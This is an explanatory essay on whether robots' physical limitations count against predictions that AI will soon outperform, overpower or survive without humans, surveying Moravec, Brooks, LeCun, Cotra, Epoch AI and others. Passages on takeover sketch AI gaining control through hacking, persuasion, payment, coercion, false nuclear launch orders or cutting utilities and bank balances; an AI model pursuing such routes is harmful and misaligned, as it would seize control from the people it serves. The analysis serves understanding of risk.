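# Robot limitations as an argument against AI that could soon defeat humans at any task

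## What the dispute is about

Some people expect AI to defeat humans at any task within a few years. Critics reply that such AI cannot be close, because today's robots handle objects poorly, break down, run out of power and misread their surroundings. Capability forecasters, who estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities, answer that robots are weak mostly because of their software, which better AI would improve, or that AI could overpower people without good robots.

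Both sides accept that AI is much better at software and mathematics than robots are at physical work. AI systems in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), reports that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. In May, by contrast, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) watched a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse whose whole job was to take boxes off a shelf, one at a time, and put them in a chute. A child could do that, and the robot needed about 40 seconds per box. Galbot, the manufacturer, said that newer installations run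 twice as fast. It also had to train the robot for each new product, which it said takes five minutes.

### Three senses of "defeat"

The prediction that AI will defeat humans at any task may mean that AI will outperform people, overpower them, or survive without them. The limitations of robots affect the plausibility of each prediction very differently.

In the labour-market sense, defeating humans means outperforming them at work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes plumbing, nursing and cooking, so the machines would need dexterity, meaning manual skill across many objects and jobs. "More cheaply" means that a robot must cost less than a worker's wage, counting its purchase, repairs and idle hours. The survey told respondents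 to judge feasibility and ignore adoption, so a capable robot that nobody had bought would still count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar concept, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more affordably than people, including physical ones. Robots' clumsiness with their hands is a direct objection to predictions of this kind.

Overpowering humans means a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. It is much less clear what this requires physically. Conquest by robot soldiers would need machines that move, fight and keep running outdoors. But Hendrycks and colleagues also define a "Cyberwarfare AI" that can run campaigns against power grids and financial systems, and their definition does not require a body. Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January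 2026, finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks for them. Weak robots therefore count against a takeover only if AI systems could not make up for them through hacking, persuasion, payment and coercion.

Surviving without people is the most physically demanding of the three. Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves if all humans died. This would require robots that can do everything from repairing power lines to making chips. Hendrycks and colleagues define the similar-sounding "Self-Sustaining AI" less strictly. It must operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A program that earned money and rented servers from human firms might qualify, although it would stop running soon after the firms' technicians stopped working.

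None of these achievements guarantees the others. AI could overpower people but be unable to survive without them. It could also keep its own power stations running for centuries and still be worse than a barber at cutting hair.

### Whether general AI includes physical work

Much of the argument depends on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), and definitions differ on whether it includes physical abilities. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions and found that most concern cognitive, meaning non-physical, tasks. In the paper's own framework, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. The paper also noted that physical capabilities seemed to lag behind others. A critic could fairly object that the framework does not require the abilities in which AI seems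 weakest.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the body even more strictly. They define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10%. They deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", so a system could score 100% and be unable to open a door. The closest they come to testing manual skill is asking a system to draw as many circles as it can with a computer mouse in 20 seconds.

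OpenAI's charter doesn't make clear whether AGI must be able to do physical work. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a good deal of valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can stop a line of research without changing what its charter means. Because the charter specifies only "most" valuable work, a system that does office work superbly and no manual work could also meet the definition.

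Other definitions require physical work. To pass the "coffee test" proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the test among proposed definitions and notes that it requires an embodied system. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the forecasting site Metaculus requires, among other things, that the AI be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent, given suitable actuators and written instructions. The most ambitious definition is that of "Physical AGI" in *Physical AI* (2026), which must act effectively across tasks, places and robot bodies, and learn new skills without being redesigned for each task.

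*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the choice between these camps as a value judgment about which work matters, and adds that physical tasks look no harder to specify than mental ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the definition used by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, because a "general" intelligence limited to cognitive tasks seems to exclude walking. A forecaster who expects AGI in two years and a roboticist who expects it in thirty may predict the same machines in the meantime and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

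### Moravec's paradox

AI is better at proving theorems than at moving boxes in a warehouse, a gap known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

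Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, describes how robots lagged behind reasoning programs. By 1965 computers were proving theorems in geometry and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old child. They took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Two decades later, the same gap existed in chess. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but someone had to type in the moves. The only machine robotics could offer for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

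Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, human ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive, and natural selection made large parts of the brain very good at both. People rarely admire these skills because everybody has them. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly in absolute terms, though this went unnoticed until there were computers to compare them with. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) contains an early form of the idea. It points out that good eyes and large brains evolved several times in mobile animals, such as the octopus, whose slow shellfish relatives have neither.

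If brains see well because they devote so much machinery to seeing, faster computers should catch up. That forecast seems to conflict with the use critics make of the paradox. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec estimated how fast computers must be. The retina detects edges and motion about 10 million times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 1 billion instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so matching it should take roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He thought mechanical arms adequate for manual work already existed, but the artificial brain was still missing.

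The estimate assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing per gram as the retina, and that someone will write the necessary software once the hardware is fast enough. The second assumption is shakier, though Moravec did say what would count against it, which is robots still lacking particular skills after their computers had matched the brain in power.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox is an observation about certain tasks at certain dates, not an established law. Testing it properly would mean plotting a sample of all tasks by their difficulty for people and for machines, which researchers have never done. They discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because those are the interesting ones, and ignore tasks that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) or hard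 for both (predicting stock prices). Leaving out those two groups produces a negative correlation among the tasks that remain. Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. People used to cite it as an illustration of the paradox, until deep learning on graphics chips sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The paradox gave no reason to expect this improvement.

Narayanan also doubts that machines can reason easily outside closed domains with clear rules and quick feedback. The proofs of 2026 do not settle this, because proof-checking software gives mathematics that kind of feedback.

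Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes a weaker claim that survives the criticism, saying only that a task's difficulty for humans correlates weakly, at best, with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. On this reading, neither AI's success at proving theorems nor robots' long record of failure at handling boxes is evidence of how soon robots will handle boxes well.

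### How a robot works and learns

A robot runs a loop. Cameras and other sensors measure its surroundings and its own state, such as the angle of each joint. Control software uses these readings to choose the next movement, and actuators, the motors and gearing at the joints, carry it out. The sensors then measure the changed scene, and the loop repeats. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) adds a power source, which for a robot that roams means a battery, and computing fast enough to meet deadlines, so that an arm stops in time when a person steps close. Software cannot make a motor produce more force than it is capable of, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the body, the limits of the actuators and the laws of physics all constrain what such a system can do.

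Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Memory is a problem for these models. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, and according to Understanding AI, the latest model from the startup Physical Intelligence can retain up to 15 minutes of observations by compressing them into text.

Developers train the networks largely on human demonstrations. A person repeatedly steers the robot through a task, often by remote control (teleoperation), and the network learns to imitate the recorded movements. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. Such recordings are scarce. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review compares the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train a language model with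 the roughly one million episodes (full records of one attempt at a task) in the largest robot datasets. An episode contains far more information than a token, so the ratio of the two numbers means little. The main difference is that the text was already available on the internet, whereas people have to perform tasks to create the robot data.

Training in simulation is cheaper. The robot practises in a computer model of itself and its surroundings, which developers must calibrate against real measurements because the training is only as good as the model. Dancing is easier to simulate than handling objects. A dancing robot mostly has to deal with the floor, and "the floor doesn't do anything", as Brian Machado, chief executive of the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water each respond differently to a grip.

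Robots can also learn by trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The software tries different actions, receives a reward or a penalty for each, and shifts towards those that were rewarded. Moravec sketched the method in 1991 with a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef and gradually switches to the other hand. A later robot in the same sketch makes this mistake in simulation first, which avoids damage to its real elbow and the cabinet.

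Teleoperation is useful for training robots, but in a demonstration video it can make them look more capable than they are. In October 2024 several of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks at a company event, and Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly controlling them remotely. If so, guests saw what the robots' hands, motors and balance could do, but a human they couldn't see was perceiving and deciding for the robots, and would have had to react if a glass had slipped. Footage of a robot working by itself can also mislead if its developers trained it only for that task in that room. Many older demonstrations failed when the lighting changed.

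A teleoperated robot is still evidence about whether hardware or software is holding robots back, which the two sides dispute. If a person can do a job by operating a robot, then the robot's body is good enough for that job and the software is what falls short, as Moravec held in 1999 and many forecasters hold now. But this conclusion applies only to that job. Pouring drinks for an evening is little evidence of whether the robot could rebuild an engine, or whether its motors would hold up after a year of use.

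## The critics' case: machines that cannot handle the physical world

The cartoonist Randall Munroe made an early version of the critics' argument as a joke. In 2012 a reader asked him how long humanity would last in a robot uprising, and he answered in *Robot Apocalypse* that people would soon win because the robots would break down or jam themselves against walls. Munroe had worked on robots at NASA and had concluded that they "never, ever work right".

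The scenario assumed that every existing machine turned on people overnight, with no improvement in technology. Experimental robots would charge at the laboratory door and fall over. Any that got through would then have to cross the rubber threshold, and most of those would end up in a nearby bathroom, attacking a paper towel dispenser. Factory robots, the largest, could not chase anyone because they were bolted to the floor.

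Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* presented the joke as reassuring, but Munroe's scenario also includes dangers outside the laboratory. Military drones would be dangerous until they ran out of fuel and missiles, and the gravest threat would be the nuclear arsenal. People have to turn the launch keys, but they receive their orders through computers, which could send false ones.

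Three years later the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, produced real footage of robots falling over. The robots had to get out of a car, climb stairs, turn valves and cut a hole in a wall with a saw. Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* argued that the footage dispelled a myth about the power of artificial intelligence, and that shutting the door seemed a very effective defence against robots. It blamed the myth on two biases. People assume that a machine that does hard things can easily do simple ones, and that a machine that does one thing can do others.

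Both biases are real, but avoiding them doesn't help the critics much. If a machine's skill at multiplication is no evidence that it can climb stairs, its falling down the stairs is no evidence that it can't break into a bank's computers. Robohub's *Why making robots is still hard* (2016) drew a narrower conclusion from the same falls, that robots needed years of further research before they would appear in everyday life.

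### The argument in premises

Without the jokes, the argument runs as follows:

1. To defeat people at any task, AI must be able to do physical tasks at least as well as people do.
2. Today's robots fail at basic physical tasks.
3. The causes of these failures are deep. They include missing data and unsuitable learning methods, which are harder to fix than ordinary engineering faults.
4. Therefore AI that defeats people at any task is unlikely to arrive soon.

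Few people defend the whole argument. Roboticists mostly make the claims about robots and leave others to draw the conclusion about AI. Rodney Brooks gives the most detailed account of what robots lack in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, but the essay is about humanoid robots and the companies developing them, and doesn't discuss whether AI could take over. Around 2018, the industry association RIA did quote Brooks in *Why AI Won't Overtake the World, but Is Worth Watching*, saying that people's biggest misconception about AI was how far along it is.

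Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.," according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He wrote that before anyone works urgently on controlling AI smarter than people, someone should have the beginning of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

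### Touch and training data

Brooks has worked in robotics for fifty years, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots. In his September 2025 essay, he first points out how little robot hands have changed. Engineers developed the two-fingered gripper in the mid-1960s, and it is still the usual robot hand. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, has proposed a humanoid Olympics of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence's robot can do a similar task, turning a sock inside out. Brooks complains that human-like hands that manage one task in a video generalize badly to others.

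Companies building humanoid robots hope that training will solve this problem. Figure and Tesla plan to teach their robots largely from video of people working. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts. The plan relies on end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to turn inputs into outputs without engineers programming the steps between. That method transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation.

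Brooks denies that those networks learned from raw data. In speech recognition, software first boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each slice into frequency bands. Engineers worked out much of this for telephone networks, where they had to know how much of a voice they could discard and still keep it intelligible. For images, software arranges the pixels in a grid that keeps neighbours together, and the first layers of the network detect the same patterns everywhere in the picture. That design imitates cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. A language model receives text already split into tokens, from a set of about 50,000 for English, and converts each token into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that reflects how it relates to the others.

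In all three cases, people had already invented ways to record speech, pictures or words so that others could hear, see or read them at another place and time. The recordings therefore kept what a human needs to understand them. No one has invented a way to record what a hand feels and replay it to another person, so no one knows which parts of the touch signal a network would need.

This matters only if dexterity depends heavily on touch, and Brooks offers two kinds of evidence that it does. The first is anatomical. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

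The second is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman needs seven seconds to take a match out of a box and light it. In the other, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips. She can still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she repeatedly fails to get one out of the box. She then fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, goes back to the box, and fumbles a match into position. Lighting it takes her about four times as long as before.

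Brooks concludes that video alone can't teach a robot to be dexterous. A film of a hand holding a match shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperation supplies only some of this missing information. According to Holson, operators usually get no force feedback at the wrist, can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them, and work to a precision of one to three centimetres. This is good enough for folding towels, which needs neither strong wrists nor sensitive fingers.

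The match videos are weaker evidence than they look. A manipulation researcher who signed as Oliver commented under the essay that the woman had used touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. Oliver expected that with more attempts she would do about as well without touch as with it. Oliver's group has built robot hands that handle objects for long periods without any sensing, because the hand's compliant material adapts to the object. Oliver still agreed with Brooks about humanoids.

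Language models are an awkward precedent for Brooks. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the world to use language well, and Brooks admits that the models succeeded without it, better than anyone expected. Another commenter argued that people were wrong to say language models lacked the right kind of data, so enough video might make up for missing touch. But the same commenter pointed out that recordings of dexterity are far scarcer than text. Fortune (2026) reports that Deepak Pathak, whose company Skild makes robot software, expects robots to fill this gap by generating data as they work. That could succeed, but robots too clumsy to be worth deploying won't generate much data.

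Robots may also not need a human sense of touch, because they can carry sensors that people lack. A third commenter listed infrared, radio, ultrasound and accelerometers, and had once built a model that estimated wrist and arm movements from a computer mouse's signals. Brooks replied that the essay disputed Tesla and Figure's promise to manage with ordinary colour cameras alone, not any of those solutions.

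This reply leaves critics of AI with only the essay's objection to one training method, and Brooks describes a promising alternative. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact, and the wearer feels resistance at the joints. Brooks considers this a long way from capturing everything a human hand does, but it shows that researchers can collect some of the missing data.

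A camera can show that a piece of fruit is squashed, but only after the robot has gripped it too hard. FT中文网's *AI does not mean the robots are coming* calls this visual feedback an imperfect substitute for touch.

### Why methods for language may not suit robots

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, thinks the problem is how machines learn to predict. He said language models have succeeded because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). AI can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but it can't deal with the real world, which is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

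Language is easy in the sense that a language model chooses the next token from a fixed list, so it can give every candidate a probability. Video has no such list, because the next frame could differ in countless ways. In Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), notes on the same visit to Davos, LeCun imagines turning a camera partway round a room and asking a model to continue the video. The model cannot know what the people out of shot look like. If it is trained to get every pixel right, it produces a blurred average of the possibilities, or a good-looking picture in which objects move wrongly.

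LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts what would follow from a possible action, given the present state of the world. It predicts only an abstract summary and ignores unpredictable details. A robot could use it to compare actions before trying one. According to LeCun, something like this is why a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt.

LeCun also argues from quantities of data, in a calculation that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second:

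16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models have through text. This doesn't prove much, because a child's view barely changes from one moment to the next, and a terabyte of vision may therefore contain far less new information than a terabyte of text. The calculation also applies only to AI trained on text alone, while vision-language-action models learn from images and recorded movements too.

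Some people who build humanoids share LeCun's doubts. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics considers it "fundamentally flawed" to think more training data is the answer. At Davos, the computer scientist Marc Pollefeys disagreed in part with LeCun, saying predicting pixels can work for narrow jobs with known starting positions. LeCun rejected even this, after 15 years of failed attempts to use such methods to understand natural video.

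LeCun hopes to solve the problem with a better kind of network trained on video, but Brooks thinks video lacks the necessary information, whatever network processes it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the abstract for V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun's group trained on internet-scale video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model enabled robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. That supports LeCun's approach, but picking up and placing simple objects depends much less on touch than lighting a match does, so Brooks could still be right about dexterity.

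How long robots will stay clumsy depends partly on whether they need better networks or better data. In PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun says that people can build the robots but can't make them smart enough. Many forecasters agree, but they disagree with him about how soon AI will become smart enough. If that depends on one missing idea, it could happen quickly.

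### Newman's list of difficulties

Steve Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (September 2026) offers a broader list, meant as a guide to what demonstration videos leave out. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do.

Newman's account of hands is more up to date than Brooks's. A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can bend), and some robot hands now have 27. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip, more than Brooks says a human fingertip has. But none of these sensors withstands heavy use, and no robot hand matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Controlling such a hand may be as hard as building it, because a floppy object can shift suddenly and the robot must react at once.

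Many of the other difficulties involve perception, planning and movement rather than hands. A robot must pick out an object in a crowded scene and see where to grasp it. It has to work out how to reach a spice bottle at the back of a shelf, and change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child darts into the kitchen. In a nursing home, it should be able to tell whether a hitch in a resident's stride is normal or the start of a fall. A robot with wheels instead of legs is less likely to topple and can carry more weight, but it can't climb stairs.

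The list mixes hardware and software problems, which support the critics to different degrees. A touch sensor that wears out is a hardware fault that software cannot repair, however intelligent it is. Newman thinks language models are already making great strides in planning, judgment and common sense, though he adds that the physical world brings further challenges. The more of these problems better software could solve, the weaker the list is as evidence about robots controlled by much better AI.

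### From "poor now" to "not soon"

Even if robots are clumsy in 2026 and the causes are deep, they could still be dexterous by 2030. To conclude that they won't be, a critic must also assume that robots are improving slowly and will continue to.

Examples of failure can't show that robots will always be limited, because they go out of date. Munroe's robots couldn't get past a door, but explain xkcd's *1955* describes a later video in which a four-legged robot with an arm grasps the handle, opens the door and holds it for another robot. One video doesn't show that robots have mastered doors, but it does show that the earlier example no longer holds for every robot.

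In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks argues that robots can't improve at the rate computing did. Computing became exponentially cheaper because engineers could halve the current in a circuit about 22 times, cutting it by a factor of about four million, and the circuit still worked. A robot that lifts a box can't shrink in that way. Brooks guesses that today's robots might be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. He adds that he first rode in a Waymo self-driving car on a freeway in 2012, and that 13 years later the service covered only limited areas of a handful of American cities. His rule of thumb, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is that robot technologies need at least ten years of improvement after a laboratory demonstration.

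These arguments are mostly about price and deployment. They count against the prediction that robots will do every job more cheaply than people within a few years, but they have much less bearing on when a laboratory will first build a robot that can do the work.

The most useful number for the critics comes from Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which rates how well robots perform the tasks that make up American jobs. It finds that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. At that pace, they would master less than a fifth of the remaining work in ten years and half of it in about 34, which supports the critics' claim that AI will not soon defeat humans at every task.

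The same study finds that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, so the claim that they fail at basic tasks seems too sweeping. The 2% figure is also an average over decades that largely preceded current learning methods. Capability forecasters expect AI to raise the rate, and a critic who simply extends the old trend assumes, without showing it, that they are wrong.

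In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun says that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path to human intelligence, because for 70 years AI has always been harder than they thought. This history is a reason to distrust confident short-term forecasts about robots, but it looks weaker as a general rule about AI after 2026, when AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

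### Which kinds of defeat the argument rules out

The argument works best against the prediction that AI will soon outperform people at every task, because a single common job that no robot can do is enough to refute it. Robots are further behind on cost than on ability, and Anthropic finds them cost-competitive with human workers for just 0.3% of job tasks. But the machines that outperform people need not be humanoids. Brooks expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots with wheels, grippers, extra arms or eyes in their hands, built for different specialised jobs. Together they might do work that no single humanoid could.

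The argument has little force against the narrower prediction that AI will outperform people at intellectual work. In November 2026, after a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's head of AI said that superintelligence was arriving. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports LeCun's retort that an AI which still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. The retort succeeds if superintelligence includes driving, but an AI that can't drive could still qualify if the word means being far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

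Clumsy robots are also a serious obstacle to AI surviving without people, because even a robot workforce that could do most repairs would stop at the first essential one it couldn't make. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will ever become self-sufficient.

The critics can rule out AI overpowering people only if they show that a takeover requires dexterous robots, which the roboticists don't try to do. Munroe's false launch orders need no robots. In 2012, the blogger Patrick Appel discussed Munroe's joke in *Bugs In The Robot Revolution* and quoted a reader who thought that machines could do the most damage by setting people against each other. The machines could stop crop irrigation, cut off gas and electricity, or set everyone's bank balance to zero.

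LeCun's argument about planning is stronger than the argument that robots are clumsy. If AI can't predict the consequences of its actions, it can't plan well, and a takeover would take a great deal of planning. But AI agents already finish long software projects, which would be hard to do without some ability to plan, at least on a computer. A system with poor foresight could also still do harm. LeCun himself said at Brown that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

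## The forecasters' case: better AI will make better robots

Capability forecasters mostly accept that today's robots are clumsy, but they doubt that this is good evidence of what robots will be like in a few years. They think robots mainly lack good software, and AI is getting better at both writing software and learning. Their case mainly concerns whether AI will soon outperform people at physical work.

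### Brains or bodies

In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra told Timothy B. Lee that companies already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots that aren't very useful, and asked him whether the problem is bad bodies or bad brains. Cotra leans towards brains, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. People had been driving cars for most of a century before any software could.

Cotra also expects robots to improve in the way language models did. Programmers once automated mental tasks one at a time, with one program for arithmetic and another for chess. Then language models learned coding, conversation, essay writing and history at about the same time, from one broad set of training data. Cotra told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that robotics was taking off for the same reasons as other AI: large models, plenty of data, and imitation. If that is right, robots should soon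 master physical work faster than their historical rate of about 2% of the remaining work each year.

Lee thinks the robots' bodies are bad too. He points out that aircraft outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building an artificial bird that uses as little energy as a real one and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic hands might likewise stay worse than living ones at certain jobs. Lee also draws a different lesson from self-driving cars than Cotra does. Ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would handle 99.99%, which proved very hard to predict. The example therefore supports Cotra's view of what the cars lacked, but also Lee's view that such a problem can take a long time to solve.

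Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle is cost, which mass production often reduces. Otherwise, the hand needs technology that doesn't exist yet, and better control software would not provide it. Cotra also says she would expect the robot route to self-sufficient AI to take longer if general-purpose robot software stagnated over the next couple of years.

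### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation helps to separate brains from bodies, because whatever a robot can do under human control, its hardware already allows.

A participant in the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* used this test to argue for software. Robots under human control can fold sheets, move boxes and get around a cluttered room, and they cost fairly little compared with salaries. If a cheap AI could steer the same robot as well as a practised person, using the same sensors, the participant expected robots to become wildly profitable at once. Later demonstrations have added to the list of tasks. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, an essay by a roboticist who expects useful home robots within a couple of years, describes a robot from the Chinese startup Sharpa that dealt blackjack at a 2025 conference while a person operated it.

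Success in this test is more informative than failure. The same essay describes a video of NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from the startup 1X, trying to load three items into a dishwasher. It took five minutes with a person controlling it remotely. The operator had all the intelligence and common sense the job requires, so the problem may be NEO's hands or the remote control, which lets operators feel little of what the robot touches. Software running on the robot could read its force sensors directly and might do better with the same body, so a teleoperated performance shows only the minimum the hardware can do.

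Critics can accept that a robot performs well under teleoperation and still doubt that it is ready for work. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. Better AI would change little of that. Another participant in the hardware-or-software discussion thought the real obstacle was return on investment, because purpose-built machines do fewer jobs but do them more cheaply and reliably.

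Forecasters can answer that good software makes up for some bad hardware. A third participant noted that engineers now buy precise sensors, soft grippers and controlled workspaces partly because their software can't cope without them. Lee similarly concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

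A more serious limitation for forecasters is that the test can show that software is the problem, but not how soon someone will solve it. Moravec blamed the software in 1999, and forecasters still blame it more than 25 years later, so they need a separate reason to expect a solution soon.

### Why robots train on so little computing power

Robots may be limited partly by how little computing power is used to train their AI models, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It found that the largest models for robotic manipulation train with about 1% of the computing power that the largest AI models in other fields use.

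Epoch collected models that researchers had tested on a real manipulation task and estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training each of 26 of them. It then fitted a trend line to the 14 that had ranked among the five largest of their time. In August 2025 that line stood at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while the line for the largest AI models of all kinds was roughly a hundred times higher, at 2.2 × 10²⁶. The size of the gap is uncertain, because it would be about 20 times or about 400 times at the ends of Epoch's 90% interval for the robot trend, and Epoch had to leave out Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics for lack of information.

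Most of even that 1% went into training the language and vision models that robot models build on, which Epoch includes in its count. The largest robot-specific training effort Epoch could identify, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10²³ operations, or 1/2,000 of the trend value for the largest models.

Several of the companies that train these robot models also train far larger models for other purposes, so they don't lack computers. Epoch infers that they couldn't yet make good use of more computing for robots. Extra computing makes it possible to train a larger network or use more examples, but a large network trained on few examples tends to memorise them. This suggests that data is the constraint. It also means that progress could be abrupt, because if the data became available, a company could immediately train a robot model with a hundred times more computing on chips it already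 had. By Epoch's trend lines, robot models in August 2025 used about as much computing as the largest AI models had in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

It is plausible to infer that data is scarce from how little computing is used to train robotics models, but the inference is indirect. Epoch's evidence that data is scarce consists of correspondence with robotics experts and public comments, such as a conference talk that compared the largest public robot datasets with the text used for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Epoch also names hardware as a possible constraint. And a company might spend little on robots because robots earn little. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, agrees that a lack of data seems to be what limits progress, but it lists as an open question why the leading AI companies have been slow to work on robotics.

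Epoch's trend lines also don't show robots catching up. The computing power used for training grew four- to fivefold a year for both groups from 2018 to 2025. The gap was about 44-fold in 2018, so if anything it widened.

### Where more data could come from

The most direct way to get more robot data is to pay people to operate robots. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year to train its first general model. In the essay, the roboticist estimates that collecting as much data in a year as a large language model learns from would cost about $1 billion. That is a large sum for a laboratory but not for the AI industry.

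An article in The Robot Report, a trade publication, objects that more teleoperation increases the dependence on human labour. It argues instead for reinforcement learning in synthetic environments, which it says turned language models from imitators of text into systems that can reason and write code. The analogy is imperfect because a computer can check a program exactly by running it, while a simulated pillow is only as realistic as the model used to simulate it.

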